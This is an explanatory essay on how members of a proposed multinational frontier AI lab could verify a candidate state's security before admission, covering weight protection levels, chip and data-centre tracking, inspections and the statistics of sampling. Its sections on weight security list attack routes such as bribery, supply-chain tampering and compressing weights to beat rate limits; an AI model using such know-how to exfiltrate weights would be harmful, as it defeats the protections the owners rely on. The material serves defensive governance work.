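# What a review before admission could verify about a state's frontier AI security

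## What is being reviewed, and for what kind of project

A pre-admission review is an examination of a state's AI security, with findings given to the members of a joint AI lab before they decide whether to admit that state. A joint AI lab is a project in which several states develop frontier AI together under shared rules, and a state applying to join one is a candidate. The review matters to members because, once admitted, the candidate might hold copies of what the lab makes, host some of its machines or send citizens to work there, and a leak through any one member would affect them all.

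### What the members would share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it two years later, and staying there is expensive. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the cost of the leading training run of 2025 (the long computation that produces a model) at about $0.5 billion and projected $6.6 billion for 2028. They projected that the cost of the leading cluster of machines would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same years. These are extrapolations from past growth, and the memo advises caution in reading them, but costs on this scale are a large part of why mid-sized states consider pooling their efforts.

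Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output improves. Most of what the developer paid for ends up in the weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A stolen copy of a model, like a stolen copy of any computer file, cannot be recalled. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice the theft months later or never. The thief runs the copy on their own machines, where the owner cannot cut off access by changing passwords or closing accounts. The thief can also pass copies on, and can often remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. The copy does become outdated as better models appear, and running it for many users takes a lot of hardware. An audit after admission might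 discover such a leak but could not undo it, which is the main argument for a review before admission.

The hardware in question is the AI chip, a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and analysts use it as a unit of computing power. Abecassis and colleagues cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s, China 231,000, and the other G7 countries together 79,000. The chips are scarce enough to be worth smuggling, and the United States restricts their export. A lab whose members could buy them more easily would be relying on each member not to let them be passed on to others.

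Data centres are the buildings that house the chips, usually by the thousand, along with the power supply, cooling and networks that keep them running. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" are each meant to hold more than 100,000 AI chips. *Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, gives three reasons why American data centres attract foreign adversaries: they concentrate sensitive data, they contain export-controlled chips, and they depend on control systems that an intruder can manipulate. All three would also apply to a candidate's data centres, and would apply more strongly once those centres held the lab's weights.

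### Proposals for a joint lab

How much a candidate's security matters depends on what it would receive as a member, and the published designs differ a good deal on this.

The most centralised is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban all training runs above a set amount of computing power on their own territory, require cloud-computing companies to block them, and verify one another's enforcement. Membership would be open, since the authors want early and credible commitments that every nation can take part. The facility would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments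 under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". *Taking control* (2023), another paper on MAGIC, adds security clearances and regular vulnerability testing.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may trade off directly against security. They would let many states join the ban but only a few people do the research, chosen through a process that weighs expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and the spread of nationalities. MAGIC therefore has an entry check for individuals but none for states. To a degree the design can do without one, because a new member would receive benefits and a say but no model weights. The other members would still need to know whether the newcomer can find and stop a forbidden training run at home. Hausenloy and colleagues leave that to "mutual verification" and don't say what a state must show before it joins.

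Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) also start from concern about the dangers of highly advanced AI. Their article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, discusses a joint international AI laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues had a different motive for the *Blueprint*. They write for what they call AI bridge powers, countries with real talent, data and computing power but too little of each to keep up with the United States and China alone. They fear that these countries will either depend on foreign models or be weak because they lack them.

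Their partnership would be semi-distributed, with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, and computing power spread across members' territory. States could take part at different levels, from founding member to research partner, in a way that takes "national security risks" into account. The memo deliberately leaves the founders to decide who would assess those risks, by what standard, and at what point in an application, so as not to pre-empt their sovereign choices. Of the designs described in any detail, this one would probably expose the members most to a newcomer's weaknesses. If training runs across several countries' data centres, the weights or parts of them are likely to sit in buildings that a single member guards.

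*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest treatment of membership, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It takes as its model Intelsat, through which states jointly built a satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All other countries, including China, could join later by buying equity and agreeing to the rules.

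Members would promise not to train models above 10^27 operations without the project's approval. They would share in its profits and decisions and be able to buy frontier chips. Votes follow equity, with 52% for the United States. Ordinary decisions take a simple majority and major ones take two thirds. Excluding a state that has declared itself willing to invest and obey the rules is a major decision, so it cannot happen if the United States objects. Admission is therefore the default, and it rests on the applicant's own statement. The draft treaty provides for no inspection that could give members grounds to exclude an applicant. It is stricter with countries that stay outside, which must *verifiably* have refrained from large unapproved training runs to count as being "in good standing".

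If the technology allows it, Forethought's proposed project would encrypt the weights, split them among the founding members and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, and the rest of the security programme is meant to stop theft by non-members. A state that joins later fits neither case. It would hold no share of the weights, and the draft places all of the project's computing power on founders' territory, so the risk would come mainly through the chips it could buy and the people it sent. A review for this project would therefore focus on export enforcement and vetting, whereas one for the *Blueprint* would begin with the candidate's own data centres.

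No working example settles what an entry check should contain. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that multinational frontier AI development had no direct precedent, and they looked to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for ways to share costs and benefits. CERN publishes its results, so its experience helps little in deciding whom to trust with secrets.

### Pax Silica

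Pax Silica is the nearest thing to an existing club. The US State Department leads this initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. It does not develop models, but how it admits states is worth examining because it has members, a founding text and a stated interest in protecting technology.

Seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth to sign, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Ten more joined in one week in June 2026, according to a State Department statement carried in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF (2026), another Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August. Another text,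 the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories by then, and the State Department had prepared a letter telling them to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's rival framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half of shared intentions. Its signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their respective policies to protect technology from undue access, influence or control. They also say they will endeavour to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of technology behind the AI economy, and they include frontier models among the areas for partnership. The declaration does not define a trusted partner. It sets no minimum security standard, no condition of entry and no procedure for checking anything before or after a state signs.

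Outside observers have had to guess at the criteria for membership. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) calls them unclear and notes that most of the early signatories qualify because they host some chokepoint in the supply chain. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* likewise concludes that members seem to have been picked for their particular strengths and because of the need to compete with China. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), which announces its signature on behalf of the EU, does not mention a prior check. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, is unlikely to see this as a criticism, since he describes it as "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" in IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

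On 15 November 2026 a smaller group, made up of the seven founding countries plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to the State Department, as reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories commit to protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. Sensitive technology includes goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage.

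Model weights would seem to fall under the first class, so a joint AI lab could build on this text. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national policies on protecting such assets, and they propose five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of advanced AI across the main sectors of the economy
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
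- the security and resilience of advanced AI

The State Department speaks of "a common baseline". In the reported terms, the ten countries share a framework for identifying *what* needs protection, but each country still decides how well to protect it. The reports contain nothing about an examination before signing. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration also doesn't specify how the governments will carry out their commitments or how outsiders could evaluate the results. The only verification scheme to come out of Pax Silica so far applies to cargo. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically and score their risk.

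A signed statement of shared principles may be good enough for a supply-chain club. A signatory that guards its technology badly disappoints the others, but signing alone did not give it any of their technology to lose. In a joint AI lab, it could lose everyone's model weights at once, and a signed statement offers little protection against that.

### Five claims and four grades of evidence

Whatever the design of the lab, a candidate that wanted to reassure its members would have to make some version of the following claims.

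1. Model weights: it can stop attackers of a stated strength from copying the weights in its care (RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-step scale for this, SL1 to SL5).
2. Data centres and computing power: it has declared all of its large data centres and what they do.
3. Chip exports: it enforces its controls well enough that AI chips on its territory do not leak to forbidden buyers.
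4. People: it vets those who would have access to the lab's secrets, and keeps out those who fail.
5. Incidents: it notices security breaches and dangerous AI behaviour, and will report them to the other members promptly and in full.

Each claim on this list has several parts, and reviewers can know some of them much better than others. Suppose a candidate declares one data centre with 20,000 AI chips. If the reviewers walk through the halls and count the chips, the number is observed, meaning they have seen or measured it themselves. If their specialists try to break into the building's network, its defences are tested, meaning the reviewers have tried them out through an attack or a drill. If the chip maker's sales records show 20,000 chips delivered to that address, the number is corroborated, meaning a source the candidate does not control supports it.

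The candidate will also say that it has no second data centre. Until the reviewers find some independent support for that claim, they are taking it on trust, relying only on the candidate's word or on a judgement of its intentions. A promise to report next year's incidents is also taken on trust, however sincere the official who makes it.

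## How a reviewer turns a state's claim into evidence

Reviewers could confirm the candidate's 20,000 chips within days, but they could search for a second data centre for months and still not be sure whether one exists. Four distinctions explain most such differences in how hard a claim is to verify, and they apply to all five of the candidate's claims.

### Four distinctions

Showing that something exists is usually much easier than showing that it doesn't. As Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a state with an important AI capability can demonstrate it, but a state without one has no comparable way to prove the lack. The obvious example in a review is a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from Epoch AI to show how much can go undetected. Epoch AI located facilities holding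 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government could do better. But satellites reliably detect only facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for some 10,000 H100s.

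Because chips are countable, reviewers can put a limit on how many might be missing. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a finite resource a state can account for, the less can be in use elsewhere. If sales records show 21,000 chips entering the country and the reviewers have found 20,000, they can replace "there is no hidden data centre" with "no more than 1,000 chips are unaccounted for". The second claim is weaker and still assumes that smugglers brought in no others, but the sales records and the reviewers' count support it.

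Reviewers can also read a security design and test whether the software follows it, but they will find it harder to learn how people work under it from day to day. Suppose the design requires a second person to approve any copying of model weights. A reviewer can try to copy a file alone and confirm that the system refuses. That test doesn't show whether colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them, or whether an engineer made an exception during an outage and forgot to remove it. The staff would know, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblowers are well suited to revealing whether most employees actually follow the security practices they are supposed to.

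Daily operation during a visit may not be typical of the year. A candidate could update its software and fully staff its night shift just for a three-week review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, ties the confidence an auditor can express partly to the length of the audit. The lowest of its four levels takes from a few weeks to a few months. The next takes months at the least and adds some continuous monitoring and interviews across several parts of the company. Logs could show how the candidate operated before the visit, but the candidate keeps them. To make them more credible, it could deposit a cryptographic commitment to each month's logs from the day it applied. This is a short string that fixes the content of a file without revealing it. Reviewers could then detect later changes to the logs, but not anything the candidate had left out from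 the start.

Intentions are the hardest to examine. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions from their study, because these give a verifier nothing to observe. Reviewers could stage a break-in and time how long the candidate's response team takes to notice it and alert the members. A good result would show that the candidate is able to report an incident, but it would be little evidence of whether ministers would let the report go out if their own intelligence service were responsible.

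Some claims are hard to verify for several of these reasons at once. For example, "Nobody copied our weights last year" asserts an absence, covers a whole year, and concerns daily operation.

### Four subgoals and six layers

The most useful framework for organising the checks comes from Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND. They wrote it for hypothetical treaties on large-scale AI, by which they mean the use of thousands of high-end chips for months. A state declares which large data centres it has and what it does with them, and a verifier has to find out whether the declaration is both true and complete. This breaks down into four subgoals:

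- The declared computations took place as described.
- They comply with the rules (for instance, the model passed a required safety test).
- The declared data centres did no large undeclared work on the side.
- There are no undeclared data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rules.

If all four hold, a state could commit a large violation only by combining small violations of several kinds. A state that means to cheat will choose the route where discovery is least likely, so the whole regime is about as strong as the subgoal it checks worst. For example, perfect monitoring of one data centre does little to prevent cheating at another that nobody is looking for.

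The framework covers rules on models, data and code, and largely leaves aside the general cybersecurity of AI companies. It therefore applies directly to the candidate's claim about data centres, and by fairly close analogy to the other claims. For vetting, reviewers would ask whether the people on the access list went through the declared checks and whether those checks were good enough. They would then ask whether anyone else at the site has access, and whether another site has its own list.

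Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to meet the four subgoals. Each layer is a method, or a set of similar methods, that could in principle cover all four by itself, so a state trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Security functions inside the chip record what it runs and sign the record | Early versions on sale; probably not secure against a state |
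| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research |
| Analog sensors | Meters record signs such as power use, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a safe channel, and perhaps a reward, for reporting violations | Usable now; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now; effectiveness unclear |
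| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with or without the state's cooperation | In use now; hard for others to check |

The chip features would reveal the most about what a chip is doing. They include hardware attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, its state or the software it runs. Nvidia and other companies already build some of this into their products, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. Securing these features against a determined state would be harder. Baker and colleagues cite a report by Intel that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of these technologies. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost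 $120 billion.

Estimates of how long better hardware would take vary widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports expert opinion ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

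Taps and sensors avoid part of the problem, since engineers can build them separately and attach them to chips already in use. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. The most complete taps would require new designs for the hardware around the chips, and nobody has fully worked out how to infer from the outside what a chip has computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, addresses both false declarations and undeclared work at known sites, but a candidate applying today would still have no proven device to install.

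For now, a review would depend heavily on people. Secrets are hard to keep when many people share them, and Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a mid-sized candidate might have only thirty people guarding its weights, all cleared by the same security service, and the odds that one would speak to foreigners are much lower. Harack and colleagues warn that where the stakes are high, a state can employ only loyal staff or keep those who have seen a violation away from the interviewers. Automation could make this worse by reducing the number of people who need to know.

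Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the candidate's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from them. But an agency that shares its evidence may reveal how it got it. A joint AI lab would probably have a few members with strong agencies and many without, and those without would sometimes have to trust another member's warning or reassurance without seeing the evidence behind it.

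### What inspectors can do now

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. They describe a low-tech system that states could set up with what already exists. A state reports its data centres and keeps a register of the chips in them. Inspectors visit, check that each chip in a random sample is in its registered location, and if necessary install cameras to guard against the removal of chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the alternative, chips that can securely prove their location remotely, was at least two years away.

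Inspections are politically difficult. MIRI's *Summary* says that they could begin almost immediately but would require a tighter and more detailed agreement among the states involved. The *Summary* is an informal digest of the report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both authors worked on the report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. It rates remote video inspection as slightly less established and invasive only during setup.

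Harack and colleagues are just as confident that inspectors can identify hardware, but they worry more about how much there is to inspect. The world has millions of AI chips. Inspecting one data centre in detail could be a substantial task, and repeating this everywhere at short intervals would be infeasible. They would therefore use inspectors for one full check of the hardware at the start, for re-checks of small parts of it after maintenance or on request, and for random visits. The approach of Scher and Thiergart still looks practicable for admission, because this objection applies much more to a worldwide treaty than to the review of one candidate with a handful of data centres.

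Neither report claims that inspectors could tell what the chips are computing by walking through a data centre. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, though they might after five years of serious effort. They judge that when states pool AI resources for a common goal, other states can already verify this, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the pool. A candidate's own data centres would lie outside a joint AI lab, so this reasoning would not cover them. If the lab sent model weights to one of those data centres, the arrangement would be closer to what the report classes as a transfer, which works only if the sender finds the risk of misuse tolerable.

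Researchers are less hopeful about finding undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a search for secret data centres could be relied on much, except perhaps for those with more than 50,000 chips, and they prefer to track chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden capacity only when a state enters the agreement, since no more chips can go missing afterwards. A thorough search before admission would then be worth doing even if nobody repeated it.

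### How much a clean result is worth

Reviewers can rarely check everything, so they need to know what a sample tells them. Suppose they draw serial numbers at random from the candidate's register of 20,000 chips and ask to see each one. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that any one draw turns up a chip in its proper place is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* draws in a row all do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of discovering that something is wrong is what remains:

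P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The same chance requires 29 draws if 10% are missing and 2,995 if 0.1% are missing. The size of the data centre hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. A few days' work could therefore make it quite risky for a candidate to divert 200 chips out of 20,000.

Random sampling works poorly when a single fault is enough to do the damage. If a foreign intelligence service controls one of a network's 5,000 user accounts, reviewers who examine 299 accounts at random have about a 6% chance (299 in 5,000) of picking that one. To reach 95%, they would have to examine 4,750. So although sampling is a good way to find chips missing in bulk, it is a poor way to judge whether an attacker can get at the weights. For that, reviewers need specialists who look where an attacker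 would.

The formula also assumes that the candidate cannot influence which items are drawn and that inspectors recognise every fault they see. If inspectors miss half the faults, 299 checks have only a 78% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of items, and raising that to 95% takes 598 checks.

What the members really want to know is how likely it is, after a clean report, that the candidate still has a serious hidden weakness. That depends on how likely a weakness was to begin with and on how good the review is at finding one. Nobody has measured either for a review of this kind, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Let the initial probability be 30%, let the review find a serious weakness 60% of the time, and let it never raise a false alarm. Of 100 such candidates, 30 have a weakness. The review finds 18 and misses 12. The 70 sound candidates also get clean reports,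 which makes 82 in all, and 12 of those 82 are wrong:

(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) ≈ 15%

The clean report has halved the risk, but about one in seven candidates with such a report would still have a serious weakness. A review that found 90% of weaknesses would lower that share to 4%, and one that found only 20% would leave it at 26%. If the members had initially thought a weakness 60% likely, a clean report from the original review would lower their estimate only to 38%. Two members can therefore agree on everything in the report and still reasonably disagree about admission.

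A second review with the same 60% chance would reduce 15% to about 6%, if its chance of finding a weakness did not depend on what the first had missed. A second team that read the same documents and interviewed the same officials would probably miss the same things. This is the best argument for combining several of the layers Baker and colleagues describe, since power-meter readings and a disgruntled engineer's account are unlikely to miss a weakness for the same reason.

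### Getting in before membership

All of this depends on the candidate letting the reviewers in. Most research on verification assumes a treaty under which states have already accepted inspections, but a candidate has not yet signed anything, so it breaks no rule by refusing to open a building. Baker and colleagues observe that under the nuclear non-proliferation regime, a verifier may presume that a member who won't cooperate has something to hide. That inference is weaker before membership. The members can refuse to admit the candidate, but they have almost no other way to put pressure on it.

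The candidate may be unable to show the reviewers much, even if it wants to. States normally exchange classified information under agreements that set who may see it and how the recipient must protect it, and the candidate may have no such agreement with some members. Without one, its officials could break their own law by answering questions about how they guard government systems. Private companies may own the relevant data centres, and the government may have no legal power to make them admit foreigners until it ratifies the treaty.

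The candidate also has time to prepare, since it chooses when to apply. Members want some of that preparation, such as replacing old locks, because it improves security. But other improvements, such as borrowed staff, last only as long as the visit. Short notice helps prevent these. In arms control, a verifier can trigger a challenge inspection by asking to see a particular site, and a candidate could agree to a few of these during the review. Harack and colleagues caution that states can abuse the right to request these inspections by naming a site they are curious about for other reasons.

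The candidate's strongest reason to refuse is that the review would expose its weak points to states that may spy on it. Arms control scholars call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because what a state reveals to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. According to an account cited by Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would learn things about the regime's security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack it. A state may therefore refuse inspection for reasons that have little to do with what the inspectors are looking for.

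Harack and colleagues expect the tradeoff to be mild for AI hardware. An inspector who walks through a data centre sees the layout, machines and cables, which are what the inspection is meant to check. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to inspections of far more sensitive missile sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. This argument is convincing for a chip count but less so for a security review, whose purpose is to find weaknesses in the defences. A list of unpatched systems would help anyone who obtained it to attack them, and a candidate that the members then rejected would have handed over that list without gaining admission.

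Managed access is the usual answer to this difficulty. The host and the inspectors agree on how far the host may shield secrets unrelated to the question. The main precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, according to Harack and colleagues, states accepted only after decades of work on verification. A member can demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory. The inspected state may then clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off its computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in some other way. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules have been tested only in exercises.

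Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar limits, for instance by weighing a covered object and measuring it from outside. Harack and colleagues note that someone would still have to devise equivalents for AI hardware. Some are easy to imagine. The candidate could cover the labels that show which customer uses which machine and let the reviewers choose which racks (the cabinets that hold the machines) to open. For records too sensitive to hand over, the reviewers could write a query, which the candidate's staff would run in front of them, showing only the answer. Both sides would need to examine the software first.

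Managed access works best when the question is narrow. A laboratory can report whether a listed chemical is present without revealing anything else about the sample, but no comparable test can show whether a network is secure. Reviewers would have to break the claim into smaller questions, such as whether any administrator acting alone can export the weights. They could then pick twenty administrators and watch each of them try, without learning how the rest of the system works. Reviewers must take on trust whatever the candidate does not let them see, so they should list those gaps alongside their findings.

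## Security of model weights

Before reviewers can check a candidate's claim that its model weights are secure, they need to know which attackers the candidate means to stop. Defenses that stop ordinary criminals may not stop an intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale, which defines each level of protection by the attacker it should stop.

### RAND's attackers and levels

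RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. From these interviews and published cases, they listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights or get closer to them. These range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, and reading the faint electromagnetic signals from a working machine. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere, and some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives full remote control of a device costs $180.

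RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), and matched a security level to each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
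| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central stores of weights, software that hinders copying, approval by several people, two layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4: routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few permitted suppliers, eight layers |

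Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The layers are independent defences, so one should still hold if another fails. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip.

RAND's experts also scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class. Eight vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a security team that has only faced criminals may never have prepared for them. Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker who can't break the encryption can look for a spare copy of the weights or bribe a technician. Reviewers therefore shouldn't average a candidate's results. For example, a site that has SL4 storage but has ignored bribery does not meet SL3.

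RAND offers the security levels as a rough guide and states that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. Two competent reviewers could therefore agree about every measure at a site and still disagree about whether it meets SL4.

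The scale was also not designed for a joint AI lab, where the candidate's government would be both the guard and a possible thief. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, though it warns that organisations will find their weights much harder to protect where the intelligence services have a history of operating against targets at home. The candidate's government could order its own staff to give it access to the weights, and stronger defences against outsiders would not prevent this. A high security level is therefore evidence of how well the candidate would keep others out, but little evidence of what the candidate itself would do with the weights.

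### The SL5 Standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security engineers from frontier labs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of the standard, version 0.1.

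The draft has 43 controls in 10 families. For each, it quotes the control from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, then adds what SL5 requires beyond it. The draft is deliberately incomplete. It focuses on requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features, and leaves most others to existing rules for classified systems and to later versions. The controls are designed against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

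The design is a set of nested zones. The outermost is the Red Zone, a hardened area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Its network has no connection to any outside network, though encrypted links may join several Red Zones. The weights are kept inside the Red Zone in Weight Enclaves, which contain only the machines that must work with the weights directly. Those machines run only software that the organisation has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. Black Zones are areas with no network path to anything protected, and they may be in the same building.

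The most distinctive control is a hardware device that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. It exploits the size of the weights. Suppose they take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the device lets through one million bits a second. Copying them out would take

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 93 days

An ordinary link inside a data centre, at 10 billion bits a second, would carry the same file in 13 minutes. The slow line could still carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second, enough for many people to use the model. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a specific limit, because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers the organisation expects. The device's great advantage is that it works even if nobody has detected the intruder. But an attacker who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size could copy them out in only 23 days,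 and one who trains an imitation on the model's answers does not need the weights.

The most awkward rule for a joint lab is that each enclave must be in a single building, with no network connecting it to another enclave. Anything too large for the slow line has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this rule may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. One speculative workaround is for the sites to exchange updates once a day by courier. The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues spreads computing power across the members' territory, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule. Members who want SL5 may have to keep the weights in one country, and a candidate that never hosts an enclave would not need its own SL5 buildings.

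The draft lets an organisation's chief security officer or site manager certify the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It would give very little in a pre-admission review, because reviewers would still be relying on the word of the candidate's own official.

### What leading labs meet now

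There is little public evidence about security at the best AI companies, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Members would therefore have difficulty using those companies as the standard for a state's security.

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, partly to stop anyone from illicitly obtaining model weights, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is a level on the company's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy keeps these protections for all its models and adds a requirement for security against insiders, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger thezvi. The policy also names RAND's SL4, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI,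 explains the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a company that kept them alone might fall behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports, and the first report published under the policy has a section on how Anthropic protects weights. An outsider reading these documents still has to take most of the security claims on trust. In March 2026, a task force was aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, so it evidently did not think that any lab had reached that level yet.

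### Grading the measures

The RAND levels and the SL5 Standard together contain well over a hundred measures, and a review could examine many of them. The table lists eleven claims a candidate might make and the grade of evidence reviewers could reasonably hope for on each.

| Claim | What reviewers could do | Likely grade | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and shielding | Run a transmitter inside and measure outside | Tested | No listening device in the structure |
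| Doors, guards and alarms | Trip an alarm and time the response | Tested | Equal alertness on other days |
| Number of copies of the weights | Find every declared copy | Observed | No copy anywhere else |
| Network links out of the zone | Trace the cables, measure the speed limit | Tested | No link added later |
| Approved software only | Try to run unsigned code | Tested | No serious flaw in approved code |
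| Two-person rule | Have one person try alone | Tested | Real scrutiny by the second person |
| Logs | Take an unusual action and look for the entry | Tested | Complete records for earlier months |
| Encryption between sites | Check the devices against public lists of certified products | Corroborated | No secret weakness in them |
| Hardware attestation | Check a chip's signature with the maker's key | Corroborated | No physical tampering |
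| Supply chain of chips and firmware | Compare the maker's records, X-ray a sample | Corroborated | No backdoor |
| No earlier theft | Search machines and logs for traces | Taken on trust | Nearly the whole claim |

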